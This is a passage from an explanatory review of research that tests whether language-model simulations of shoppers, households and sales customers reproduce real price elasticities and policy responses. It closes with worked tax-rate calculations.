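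The difference can be large. Suppose a shopper's chance of buying a cola falls by 5 percentage points for every 10% it costs above its rival's price. If the cola's price rises by 20% and the rival's stays the same, the chance falls by 10 points. If the model also raises the rival's price by 15%, the cola costs only about 4% more than the rival, and the chance falls by about 2 points. The response would then appear to be about a fifth of its true size.

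At low prices, the same process could make simulated shoppers buy less as the price falls. A yogurt at 40% of its usual price may be about to expire, so a sensible shopper might not buy it. This is a plausible explanation for the inverted U, but we can't tell from the filled-in blanks how much each assumption affected purchases.

Gui and Toubia also argue more generally that if a researcher uses the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers, no model can answer both correctly, however advanced it is. That is true, but it doesn't determine which question a model will answer. A future model might treat every such prompt as an experiment and get the causal question right. The blanks provide the evidence that GPT-4o-mini doesn't do this.

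### Fixing the rival's price

One remedy is to specify more of the situation in the prompt. Before setting any price, Gui and Toubia had the model generate 500 shoppers for each product, with ages, incomes, occupations and household sizes. They then asked each shopper about every price. This moved the average demand curve closer to the human one but did not fully solve the problem.

For Coca-Cola, they also fixed the price of a competing brand at $8.26, the same as Coke's regular price. The simulated shoppers bought Coke when it cost no more than its rival and refused it when it cost more, so the demand curve became a step, with demand collapsing somewhere between $8.26 and the next price tested, $9.91. If the simulated shoppers followed the same rule at other prices, a large enough tax on Coke alone would end its sales, while a tax that raised both brands to the same new price would have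 no effect. Real shoppers don't all check the rival's price, and some prefer Coke.

Gui and Toubia blame focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, may also have contributed. They set it to zero for these shoppers, so the model always gave its most probable answer. If a price rise cut a shopper's chance of buying from 60% to 40%, that shopper would go from always buying to never buying, which makes a gradual decline in demand look steeper. But 500 shoppers with different incomes should still have stopped buying at different prices, so the temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

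### Pampers against Huggies

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, found a more gradual curve when they asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. They fixed Huggies at 30 cents a diaper and varied Pampers from 25 to 40 cents. They kept the usual randomness in the answers and collected 1,000 at each price. GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when it was cheaper than Huggies. Above 30 cents, Pampers' share declined gradually and fell to about half at 34 cents, with small, unexplained rises at 35 and 40 cents.

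The prompt in this study described both brands. In a side test without the descriptions, GPT-4o tended to compare the two prices and little else, much like the Coca-Cola shoppers. A few sentences of product information can therefore determine whether simulated demand falls suddenly or gradually as the price rises.

Even the gradual curve is steep in places. Sun and Zhang fitted a standard model of brand choice to the answers, in which each extra cent lowers a brand's utility by 0.463. In this model the own-price elasticity is

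0.463 × price in cents × (1 − market share)

At 30 cents, the fitted share of Pampers is about 93% and the elasticity is about 1. At just under 36 cents, the two brands split the market evenly and the elasticity is about 8. These values are calculated from the published coefficients. The average elasticity for real brands, 2.62, lies between them, so a test at a single price could have made the simulated shopper seem either less sensitive to price than real shoppers or far more sensitive.

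The fitted coefficients also imply that the simulated shoppers would almost never choose "neither" at any of the tested prices. If both brands went up by 5 cents, they would buy as many diapers as before. Real parents may also be slow to give up diapers, but the study has no human answers for comparison. For most products, a planner can't assume that nobody will stop buying when prices rise.

Sun and Zhang mainly wanted to measure a model's response with few runs. They recorded the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each brand just before naming one, instead of counting its answers. With a single run at each price, counting answers gave an average price coefficient of −8.75, about 19 times the size of the model's long-run value of −0.463, while the probabilities gave −0.468. With so few answers, the data often show a clean switch from one brand to the other, which makes the fitted curve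 almost vertical. Getting within 10% of the long-run value with 95% confidence took 93 runs per price by counting answers, but only 5 by using probabilities. A small simulation that asks each question once and counts the answers may therefore greatly exaggerate its shoppers' price sensitivity.

### More detail about the shopper

Adding detail about the shopper rather than the rival brand can also reduce accuracy. Gui and Toubia used a panel of people who had answered the same pricing questions and completed long surveys about themselves. They built simulated shoppers from these surveys, adding personal traits in twelve stages, and compared the simulated answers with the panel's. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the simulated and human probabilities of buying across all products and prices.

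With only demographic details, such as age, education and income, the error was 0.225, or 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097. Adding further measures, including patience, attitudes to risk, financial literacy and environmental concern, raised it to 0.203, and with personality traits included it was 0.193.

Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism is again responsible, because mentioning a shopper's environmental attitudes in the prompt gives those attitudes more weight than they would have in a supermarket. They added the traits in only one order, so a trait that seemed to make the simulation worse when added late might have improved it if added earlier. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that a longer biography makes a better simulated person. The most useful addition was a single score directly related to spending.

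### Describing the experiment to the model

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. The revised prompt asks the model to act as an expert predicting how customers will behave, rather than as a customer. It also explains that each customer sees one price, drawn at random from a stated range, without knowing that it is random. They call this unblinding because experimenters normally keep participants blind to the design. Unblinding reduced GPT-4o-mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397. Across GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, the improvement ranged from 1% to over 60%.

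An error of 0.532 is worse than predicting a 50% chance of purchase for every product at every price, since that prediction could never be off by more than 0.5. The improved error of 0.397 is still an average miss of about 40 percentage points.

The revised prompt made several changes at once, so the information about randomisation may not account for all of the improvement. The model's task changed from playing a customer to predicting one. The prompt also gave the range of tested prices, from zero to twice the regular price. The midpoint of that range is the regular price, which could have helped the model recognise a bargain. Giving the model the range without mentioning the random draw, or the new role without the range, would help to separate these effects.

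The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on the human survey answers. They divided the products into four groups, such as beverages and household supplies, trained the model on three and tested it on the fourth. In a second version, they added records of Amazon purchases to the training data. These records don't include cases where someone saw a price and decided not to buy.

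| Further training | Error with the customer prompt | Error with the experiment described |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, customer prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, experiment described | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon records, customer prompt | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon records, experiment described | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the improvement came from the human data. Fine-tuning alone reduced the error from 0.532 to 0.134, and describing the experiment during both training and testing reduced it further to 0.113. Describing the experiment helped more with the mixed data. The model trained with the customer prompt had an error of 0.233, and describing the experiment during testing alone reduced this to 0.126.

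This is encouraging for anyone who already has good human data on similar products. The test products were new to the model, but the question type, price range and survey population were the same as in training. The answers were also statements about what people would buy, so a model that matched them perfectly might still not match what shoppers actually buy.

A low average error doesn't guarantee an accurate elasticity either. Suppose 60% of people would buy a product at its regular price and 50% would buy it after a 20% increase, an elasticity of about 0.8. A model that is 11 points off at each price could predict anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 12. Errors at neighbouring prices probably tend to be in the same direction, which would make the slope more accurate than these extremes. Gui and Toubia could check this by comparing the slopes of the human and simulated curves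 for each product.

### Shoppers on a tight budget

The studies discussed so far used written descriptions of products. Kim and colleagues showed pictures of supermarket shelves to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each shelf held 12 products from one category, such as soft drinks, with a letter beside each product and a price tag below it. The researchers set each price at random to 80%, 100% or 125% of the list price. The model had to give the letter of the one product it would put in its basket.

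The basic prompt described the model as a shopper looking for a certain kind of product. With this prompt, price had little effect on what three commercial models chose. The estimated elasticities were +0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5, +0.08 for Qwen3.8-Flash and +0.36 for GPT-6 Luna. A positive elasticity means that a product sold more when its price was higher, but none of these estimates differed reliably from zero. The models could read the price tags, since they found the product with a given price on at least 99% of shelves.

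Kim and colleagues then changed the prompt to describe "a shopper on a tight budget". On the same shelves, a 1% price increase now reduced a product's sales by 2.28% for Qwen3.8-Flash, 2.69% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.64% for GPT-6 Luna. The first two are close to the average of 2.62% for real brands. The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis on shelves without tags, using the prices the tags would have displayed, so the models were responding to the prices on the tags.

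A few words in the prompt moved the elasticity from roughly zero to between 2 and 6, so whoever writes the prompt has much the same control over the result as the designer who picks the effort exponent for a reinforcement-learning worker. The match with the human average is also less reassuring than it looks, because that average covers all shoppers, not just those with tight budgets. If 30% of a simulated population had tight budgets and behaved like Claude Haiku 5.5, and the rest ignored prices, the population's elasticity would be only about 0.8.

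Kim and colleagues also offered budget shoppers two identical packs, one at 80% of the list price and the other at 125%. Qwen3.8-Flash, playing a budget shopper, picked the cheaper pack in 58.7% of the cases where it chose one of the two. Its elasticity of 2.28 implies about 75%, and a real person short of money would hardly ever choose the more expensive pack. The result is evidence of a response to price, as Kim and colleagues say, but it also shows that simulated shoppers can make very unrealistic individual choices even when their average response to price is realistic.

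All three models also favoured the product labelled A. Its odds of being chosen were 2.3 to 8.8 times those of a product with an average letter in the same position. If the letter has the same effect on budget shoppers, the label A raises a product's odds about as much as a 30% price cut. Kim and colleagues varied the labels to separate this effect from the effect of price. In a simulation that always labels the cheapest product A, the preference for the letter would look like sensitivity to price.

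The shelf test also requires the shopper to choose something, so it can measure switching between products but not the decision to buy nothing. Kim and colleagues also ran a larger simulation in which the same models plan whole shopping trips. When half of the products changed price by 20%, the elasticity was 1.09, within the wide range of 0.70 to 2.62 that Kim and colleagues use for real products. When half of the categories changed price, it was 0.21, just below the human range of 0.27 to 0.81. A much simpler shopper that followed fixed rules scored 0.57. All the simulated shoppers had budgets, and the simulator included a fixed response to price, although the language-model shoppers kept most of their response when that was removed. These shoppers would probably react too weakly to a tax on a whole category.

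### Price-conscious buyers and their sellers

In shops where staff talk to customers, a buyer's response to a price may also depend on the sales pitch. *What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes RetailSim, a simulation in which one language model sells and another buys. The seller presents the product, and the buyer asks questions and then decides whether to buy it. The researchers ran the simulation with eight models and gave each buyer a persona that was either sensitive or indifferent to price, along with traits such as pickiness.

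Choi and colleagues tested the original price and prices 5% and 10% above and below it. The elasticity was 2.58 for price-sensitive buyers and 0.76 for price-indifferent ones. The researchers take this as a sign of realism, because price-conscious customers respond more in real markets. But the simulated buyers were told to care about price to different degrees, so a difference in the right direction mainly shows that the models follow instructions. Someone choosing a price needs to know the size of the difference and how many real customers belong in each group.

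The results for all buyers together leave more doubt. The purchase rate was 64.8% at a 10% discount, 57.7% at the original price and 56.6% at a 10% increase. These rates imply an elasticity of about 1.1 for discounts but only 0.2 for price increases. A shop that tested only discounts would expect a price increase to lose five times as many sales as it did in the simulation. Choi and colleagues don't give margins of error for these rates, and chance could account for some of the difference.

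The researchers also report an overall elasticity of 0.81, which is hard to reconcile with the two group figures. If both groups' figures applied to the same sales, price-sensitive buyers could have made only about 3% of all purchases. They calculated the group elasticities separately for each product, so products that few people bought may have strongly influenced the group figures.

Choi and colleagues tested how much of the response came from their prompts. Removing the persona from the purchase decision left the overall elasticity almost unchanged, at 0.89. When they also made the wording about price more neutral, the elasticity fell by nearly half, to 0.48.

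When Choi and colleagues removed the persona from only the purchase decision, one group of buyers was still 2.25 times as elastic as the other. They attribute this gap to price reasoning built into the models, but buyers with no persona at all would have no reason to behave as two groups. The persona probably still shaped the earlier conversation with the seller, which remains part of the buyer's prompt.

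Models also have their own tendencies without an assigned persona. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a classifier to infer buyers' traits from their behaviour and applied it to five models. It labelled only Gemini-3.1-Pro price-sensitive. The other four seemed to respond little to price, like the shoppers without a budget in Kim and colleagues' study.

### Prices in a simulated city

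Prices can also be set within the simulation. In *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), language models play the households, firms, government and central bank of a growing city. Each month households see the prices of food, clothing and other goods and decide what to buy, while firms decide what to charge. Feng and colleagues list the price elasticity of demand among the economic patterns their city reproduces.

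The relationship between prices and sales in the city is harder to interpret than a response to a price set by an experimenter, because firms adjust their prices to supply and demand. A popular product may become expensive because many households want it. A chart of prices against sales would then understate how much a price increase deters buyers, and could even slope upwards. Economists have the same difficulty with real sales records. Feng and colleagues also study price changes imposed from outside, which are a better test.

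The city's rules also affect how households respond to prices. Households must buy a minimum of certain essentials. If the minimum is set as a sum of money, a household that buys only the minimum of bread will buy about 9% less when the price rises by 10%, an elasticity of about 1. If the minimum is set as a quantity, the same household will buy the same amount of bread as before, an elasticity of zero. In both cases the rule determines the household's response, regardless of what the language model has learned about people.

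### Willingness to pay

The best-known favourable evidence concerns willingness to pay, the most a person would give for a product or an extra feature. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose between products with different features and prices, and generated hundreds of answers to each question. The amounts they inferred from these choices were realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies. Fine-tuning the model on earlier surveys brought its answers closer to people's, even for features the surveys had not covered.

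The improvement did not extend to new product categories or to differences between groups of customers. These limits matter to a planner because a tax or subsidy often applies to many categories and affects rich and poor households differently. Gui and Toubia's fine-tuned model did better on new categories, but it was trained on data from about 30 other products.

A model can match shoppers' average willingness to pay and still get the price elasticity wrong. As in the choice between jobs, the response to a small price change depends on how much people's maximum prices vary around the average. If a model's answers are too similar, its simulated purchases will fall too sharply as the price rises past that average.

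A broader study cited by Gui and Toubia fits this pattern. Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, but it systematically overestimated their size. Such a model may work well for a company that wants to know which of five features customers value most. But setting a price or a tax requires knowing the size of the response, which simulated shoppers predict least reliably.

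The table gives elasticities as positive sizes, except for the shoppers without a budget, whose estimates have the opposite sign from normal demand.

| Study | Model | Prompt | Response to price | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and Toubia | GPT-4o-mini | Customer, product and price | Inverted U; error of 0.532 | Survey of 991 people, whose demand slopes down |
| Gui and Toubia | GPT-4o-mini | Coca-Cola with the rival's price fixed | Step at the rival's price | None with a fixed rival price |
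| Gui and Toubia | GPT-4o-mini | Experiment described | Error of 0.397, or 0.113 after fine-tuning | Same survey |
| Sun and Zhang | GPT-4o | Pampers, Huggies or neither, with descriptions | About 1 at 30 cents and 8 near 36 cents, from fitted coefficients | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Three vision-language models | Shopper, no budget mentioned | +0.05 to +0.36, none reliably different from zero | Average of 2.62 for brands |
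| Kim and colleagues | Same three models | Shopper on a tight budget | 2.28, 2.69 and 5.64 | Average of 2.62 for brands |
| Kim and colleagues | Same three models, mixed | Whole shopping trips with a budget | 1.09 for products, 0.21 for categories | 0.70 to 2.62 for products, 0.27 to 0.81 for categories |
| Choi and colleagues | Eight language models | Price-sensitive or price-indifferent persona | 2.58 and 0.76 | General rule that price-conscious buyers respond more |
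| Feng and colleagues | Language-model households and firms | Monthly report with the city's prices | Listed among the patterns reproduced | General economic pattern |
| Brand and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Choices between products | Realistic average willingness to pay | Estimates from human studies |

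## Predictions checked against records of real households and customers

*HouseholdBench* covers far more of economic life than the experiments and shopping tests described so far. It gave language models the recent histories of real American households, asked what each household did next, and compared the predictions with the households' survey answers. The best models predicted better than a simple rule of thumb, but they overstated some of the households' reactions and missed others almost entirely.

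### Thirty-two questions about American households

The researchers built 32 tasks from six data sources. The Consumer Expenditure Survey records spending, the Current Population Survey records work and unemployment, and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed the same families since 1968. Surveys by the University of Michigan and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York mainly measure expectations. The sixth source is the US census. Eighteen of the tasks are ordinary forecasts, such as predicting a household's spending over three months. The other 14 are policy-response tasks, which add an outside change such as a tax rebate, a lost job or a hypothetical rise in income.

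One prompt describes a 48-year-old widow in the South with an income of $28,500. It lists what she spent in each of the previous three quarters and describes the state of the national economy. It also mentions the 2001 tax rebates, from which she received $300 this quarter and $300 the quarter before. The model has to state how much she spent this quarter, and the correct answer is $4,643.

The researchers compared 13 language models, eight from OpenAI and Anthropic and five that anyone can download, with two simpler forecasts. The first, a no-change baseline, assumes that a household will repeat its last recorded behaviour, or that a policy will have no effect. The second is a gradient-boosted tree, a statistical method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The researchers trained a separate gradient-boosted tree for each task on real households' answers, while the language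 models had no training on the tasks.

For answers that are numbers, the score is

relative error = Σ|predicted − actual| / Σ|no-change − actual|

A score of 1 means the predictions were no better than the baseline, which assumes that nothing changes, and a score of 0.9 means the errors were 10% smaller than the baseline's. Across all 18 numeric tasks, the tree scored 0.81. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.88, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.92. Four of the 13 models did no better than the baseline. On the numeric policy-response tasks alone, Fable 5.1 reduced the error by 13.6%, Claude Opus 5 by 9.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.7%, compared with about 21% for the tree.

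Fable 5.1's result is respectable, because a government considering a new policy has no records of how people reacted to it and so can't train a tree. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang propose measuring a language model's built-in knowledge by the number of real observations a statistical method would need to predict as accurately. When they applied this measure to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, they found that language models hold considerable predictive information about some economic variables.

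The models did equally well on survey answers released after their training data ended, so they probably had not memorised individual households. That check can't cover the older policies, though. Economists have published well-known studies of the 2001 rebates and the 2008 stimulus payments, and the models may have learned the average effects from them, which they could not do for a new policy.

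### What a smaller error measures

A model can have a lower error on a policy task without predicting the response to the policy any better. The widow spent $4,797, $3,966 and $4,046 in the three earlier quarters. The no-change baseline predicts another $4,046, which is $597 too low. The average of the three quarters is $4,270, which is $373 too low. Averaging her past spending therefore cuts the error by more than a third without using any information about the rebate.

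Her spending also moves by hundreds of dollars from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to tax. Spending a third of her $300 rebate would add only $100. A model that ignored the rebate could therefore score nearly as well as one that predicted her response to it exactly, so part of the 13.6% may come from better predictions of ordinary spending.

A more direct test would give the model the same household with and without the rebate, and compare the difference between its answers with the effect economists have estimated. The researchers already have the prompts for this. The test would measure the response to the rebate, which is what a planner needs.

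### Spending a rise in income

In one task, models directly predict how households would respond to a rise in income. The New York Fed's survey asks people what they would do if their household income permanently rose by 10%. The median household says it would spend or donate 5% of the gain, while Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predict 30% to 40%.

If the models are wrong, the error could be expensive for a government that relied on them. To get households to spend an extra $1 billion, it would have to raise their incomes by about $2.9 billion if they spent 35% of the gain, and by $20 billion if they spent 5%. But the survey answer may be less realistic than the models' predictions. In standard economic theory, a household whose income has risen permanently can afford to spend more every year, so it should spend most of the gain. Even for one-off windfalls, Regmi and colleagues cite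 a typical range of 20% to 50%. If people spend at least that much of a lasting raise, the models are closer to real behaviour than the survey is.

People may say they would spend little of a gain because saving sounds sensible, or because they haven't yet thought of anything to buy. The household in the benchmark's example says it would spend 1% of a gain but cut its spending by 70% of an equal loss. It may well give both answers sincerely and still spend more than 1% once the money arrives.

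The models were also given a slightly different question. The survey asked people to divide the gain among spending or donating it, saving or investing it, and paying off debt. The published prompt asks only for the share spent or donated, without listing the alternatives, which probably raises the models' figure. It also doesn't say that the change in income is permanent, which in theory should lower the figure, because people have less reason to spend a gain that may not last.

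The median can also be far below the average. If 60% of households would spend 5% of the gain and the other 40% would spend 75%, the median is 5% but the average is 33%. A model that predicted 33% for everyone would get total spending right despite being wrong about every household. This can't fully explain the models' overestimates, because the researchers still find them when they measure bias with averages. But a planner who cares about total spending should compare averages before correcting a model towards the 5% median.

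Bank records of households that had received a lasting raise would be a better standard than either answer. The gap between 5% and 35% shows that the models are poor at predicting how people answer this survey. It doesn't show how well they predict actual behavior, which no one has yet checked against such records.

### Workers who stay unemployed

When the answer is a category instead of a number, the models predict too little change rather than too much. In one task, the model is told that a person is unemployed and must predict whether, a month later, the person will be employed, unemployed or no longer looking for work. About half of the real workers were still unemployed, but the three frontier models predicted that 94% to 100% of the workers would be.

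A model could make this mistake even if its probabilities were exactly right. Suppose every worker has about a 50% chance of staying unemployed, a 30% chance of finding a job and a 20% chance of giving up the search. A model that always predicts the most likely outcome will predict that nobody finds a job. GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer for every person in five of the nine tasks of this kind.

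That may be a sensible way to forecast one person, but it makes a poor simulation. If half of those still unemployed left unemployment each month, a group of 1,000 unemployed people would shrink to 125 after three months. In a simulation where 97% stayed unemployed each month, 913 would remain. Asking the model for the probability of each outcome and drawing one at random would avoid this error if the probabilities were right.

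The benchmark includes a policy version of the same task, with workers who were unemployed between 2008 and 2014. Governments lengthened and then shortened unemployment benefits during those years, and the prompt includes the number of weeks of benefits available in the worker's state. The models again predicted that too many people would stay unemployed, and they missed every worker who left the labour force.

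Those missed exits matter because longer benefits may keep some people looking for work who would otherwise have given up. People usually have to search to keep their benefits. A simulation in which nobody gives up can't show this effect, so a planner using it to compare 26 weeks of benefits with 52 would probably find little difference, whatever the real effect.

### Wages, hours and a partner's job loss

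Two of the policy-response tasks are especially close to the elasticities that a tax planner needs. In the first, people state the lowest hourly wage they would accept for a new job and how many hours a week they would like to work at that wage. In the example, a worker who earns $9 an hour for a 40-hour week answers $9.81 and 40 hours. These answers give one point on the worker's labour supply curve. Calculating an elasticity takes at least two points, so a model could predict both answers correctly and still be wrong about how the worker would respond to a raise.

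The second task uses interviews from 1968 to 1992 with couples in which one partner had lost a job. The model has to predict how much the other partner worked and earned in the year of the job loss and the year after. Economists often expect the other partner to work more to replace the lost income. In the example, a woman worked less the year her partner was laid off. Her hours fell from 2,000 the year before to 1,760, then rose to 1,984 the following year.

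The researchers found the largest overestimates on the policy-response tasks, and they describe this as predicting stronger responses than households report. That description fits the income question, where the answer is itself the response. It doesn't fit every task, because bias is measured as the predicted number minus the reported one. An overestimate of food spending after a job loss, for example, would mean that the simulated household cut back too little.

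The consequences for policy would also depend on the error. If a model overestimated the lowest wage people would accept, its simulated workers would turn down jobs that real workers would take, and a planner might offer a larger wage subsidy than real workers needed. A planner might also set unemployment benefits too low if the model overestimated how much people worked after a partner's job loss, because simulated families would replace more of the lost income than real families do.

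### Training on ordinary behaviour

Fine-tuning on human answers greatly reduced the errors of Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers, but the test asked the same question as the training data, only about new products. The HouseholdBench researchers ran a harder test. They fine-tuned two downloadable models, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B, on about 100,000 examples from the 18 ordinary tasks, then tested them on the policy-response tasks, which they had kept out of the training data.

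The table gives relative errors on numeric tasks. An error above 1 is worse than predicting no change. Some rows use the average of 16 predictions for each household, which removes much of the random variation in a model's answers.

| Method | Ordinary tasks | Policy-response tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted tree, trained on each task | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no training on the tasks | 0.89 | 0.86 |
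| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, average of 16 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned, average of 16 | 0.87 | 1.03 |

On ordinary tasks, fine-tuning and averaging brought both models slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, which is impressive for a model as small as Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers say the improvement carries over to policy responses, and the smaller model's error does fall, from 1.43 to 1.13. A planner would still have done better by assuming that the policies had no effect. The larger model became worse at predicting numeric policy responses after fine-tuning. A training method that penalises wrong numbers more the further they are from the right one helped a little, but the best score was still 1.01.

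Fine-tuning did improve both models' predictions of categories, such as whether a worker who had lost a job was employed again. But the models learned how households usually behave without learning to predict how much a policy changes that behaviour. On most ordinary tasks, a model can do well by predicting that next quarter will resemble the last few, which helps little when a new policy gives people a reason to act differently.

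These scores don't measure the variety that averaging removes. An average of 16 answers is a good guess for one household, but a population built from averages varies less than the real one. It could therefore respond as abruptly as the simulated applicants for call-centre jobs.

### Customers who say no

Unlike a survey answer, a purchase costs the customer money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child, and payment records confirm that 793 of them paid.

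Chen took 374 of these conversations and stopped each one at up to three points. At each point, a language model was given a description of the parent and the conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. A second language model assigned the real message and the simulated one each to one of five stages, from resisting to deciding to buy. Both messages followed the same conversation, so differences between them can't come from what the sales agent had said.

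Among parents who never paid, 25% of the real messages were resistant, compared with 14% of the simulated ones. The parent seemed to be considering a purchase in 22% of the real messages and 40% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" After a sales pitch, customers (buyers and non-buyers together) seemed to be considering a purchase in 45% of 161 real messages and 75% of 161 simulated ones. After a neutral question from the agent, the real and simulated shares were almost the same.

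A company that tested its sales agent on these simulated customers could conclude that pitching works much better than it does. It would be badly misled if it measured success by customers' interest. The same share of simulated and real non-buyers, 4.3%, were on the point of buying, so if the company measured sales instead, the size of the error would depend on whether the extra interest led to simulated purchases later in the conversation, which Chen didn't test.

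Chen also told the model that the parent might be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. On a scale where each stage counts as one point, this cut the model's average overstatement of non-buyers' interest from 0.40 to 0.10. But the model went from overstating eventual buyers' interest by 0.09 to understating it by 0.19. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

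This conclusion is too pessimistic, because even a perfect simulation would produce errors like these. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one is at stage 3 and will go on to buy, while the other is at stage 1 and won't. The conversations don't distinguish them, so at best the simulation will produce each kind of reply half the time, for an average of stage 2. Its replies will then seem, on average, one stage too keen for the non-buyer and one stage too reluctant for the buyer, even though the mix is exactly right.

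The errors after the new instruction look much like this, and they nearly cancel across the two groups, at −0.04. The original prompt produced estimates of interest that were too high in both groups, and the instruction appears to have removed most of that bias. This is a large improvement for a planner who needs to know how many people will buy but not which ones.

The study covers one unusual service in one country, and a language model judged every message. It measures reactions to a sales pitch, not to a price, so it provides no estimate of price elasticity. Still, it suggests that simulated people may be too willing to agree to whatever is proposed, which a planner could easily mistake for a strong response to a policy.

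### Realistic answers and wrong effects

The example of the widow's spending showed that a prediction can improve without getting the response to a policy right. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this happens in practice, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Participants reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and could complete a task that let them plant up to eight trees.

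Li and Ji gave three small language models each participant's profile and the message that person had seen, then had the models predict the person's answers. They measured how far each simulated answer was from the real one and how well the simulation reproduced the effect of each message, meaning the difference in answers between people who saw it and people who saw nothing.

As with the simulated shoppers, a simulation can give nearly correct answers and still misestimate the effect of a message. It can also get the effect exactly right with wrong answers if, for example, they are 10 points too high both with and without the message.

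On a 100-point scale, the models predicted individual answers about as accurately as two simple regressions, with errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with only about 4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers. Checking only the individual answers would have missed this difference. Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

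Choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers look can make the predicted effects less accurate. A prompt that included the answers of six similar real participants gave the most realistic answers with all three models, but it increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For tree planting, the error of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt that had the models reason about a person's values and beliefs before answering reduced the error in eight of the nine comparisons, but a researcher judging prompts only by realism would not have consistently chosen it.

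Tree planting was the hardest outcome to predict, and the closest of the three to a decision about work, because it required people to act and not just state an opinion. In the human data, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with tree planting (0.11). In the data from GPT-4o-mini the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values and beliefs. The simulated people acted on their opinions far more consistently than real people do. If the same is true of taxes, simulations may overstate how much workers who resent a tax rise cut their hours.

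Li and Ji found the same weak link between realistic answers and correct effects in two other experiments with 20,785 participants. All three experiments concern climate change, and the models tested are small and no longer new. Larger models may estimate effects better, but researchers would have to compare their estimates with measured effects to find out, because more realistic answers would not show it.

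Li and Ji also cite earlier comparisons in which language models correctly predicted the order and direction of experimental effects but exaggerated their size. Luke Hewitt and colleagues' GPT-4 forecasts of 70 American experiments, mentioned earlier, show the same pattern. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Hewitt and two co-authors reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

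Exaggerated effects can make a policy look worth its cost when it isn't. Suppose a training programme costs $2,000 per person and raises employment by 4 percentage points, so each additional job costs $50,000. A model that doubled every effect would still rank this programme correctly against the alternatives, but it would put the cost of each job at $25,000. A government willing to pay up to $30,000 per job would then fund a programme it should have rejected.

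## How a wrong elasticity changes the rate a planner chooses

An exaggerated effect changes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund a training programme, only if it pushes the estimate past the cut-off. A tax rate can take any value, so any error in the elasticity changes it at least slightly. The calculations below combine simple formulas with elasticities from the simulations and the human studies to illustrate how far the rate moves and how much is lost as a result. They are not forecasts for any real country or shop.

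### Income taxes

The table gives the rates that raise the most revenue at five elasticities. The top rates use the formula 1/(1 + ae), where e is the elasticity and a is 1.5, Diamond and Saez's figure for the richest one per cent of Americans. The last column gives the share of the highest possible revenue that the planner's flat tax would fail to raise. It assumes that real people have an elasticity of 0.25, so a flat tax of t raises revenue in proportion to t(1 − t)^0.25.

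| Elasticity the planner uses | Where it comes from | Top rate | Flat rate | Revenue lost if the truth is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Midpoint of human estimates | 73% | 80% | None |
| 0.364 | GPT-4o tax survey | 65% | 73% | 1.5% |
| 0.87 | Measured in the AI Economist | 43% | 53% | 17% |
| 1.28 | GPT-4o-mini tax survey | 34% | 44% | 29% |
| 3 | Best-performing value in the AI Economist | 18% | 25% | 57% |

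A planner using GPT-4o's average elasticity would set a flat tax of 73% instead of 80%, but would lose only 1.5% of the revenue because revenue barely changes near its peak. A planner that relied on human studies could easily do worse. If the true elasticity is 0.25, using the low end of Saez and colleagues' range (0.12) loses 4.5% of the revenue, and using the high end (0.40) loses 2.4%. Larger errors cost far more. GPT-4o-mini's average elasticity is three and a half times GPT-4o's, but using it would lose about 19 times as much revenue.

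A planner also loses revenue when simulated people respond too weakly to taxes. With an elasticity of 0.05, it would set a flat tax of 95% and lose 17% of the revenue it could have raised, the same share as with an elasticity of 0.87. The language-model subjects in DeBacker and Ghenis's laboratory experiment worked nearly all their available hours under both flat taxes. A planner that treated their response as zero would set a tax of 100% and collect nothing from real people.

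### Taxing too little and taxing too much

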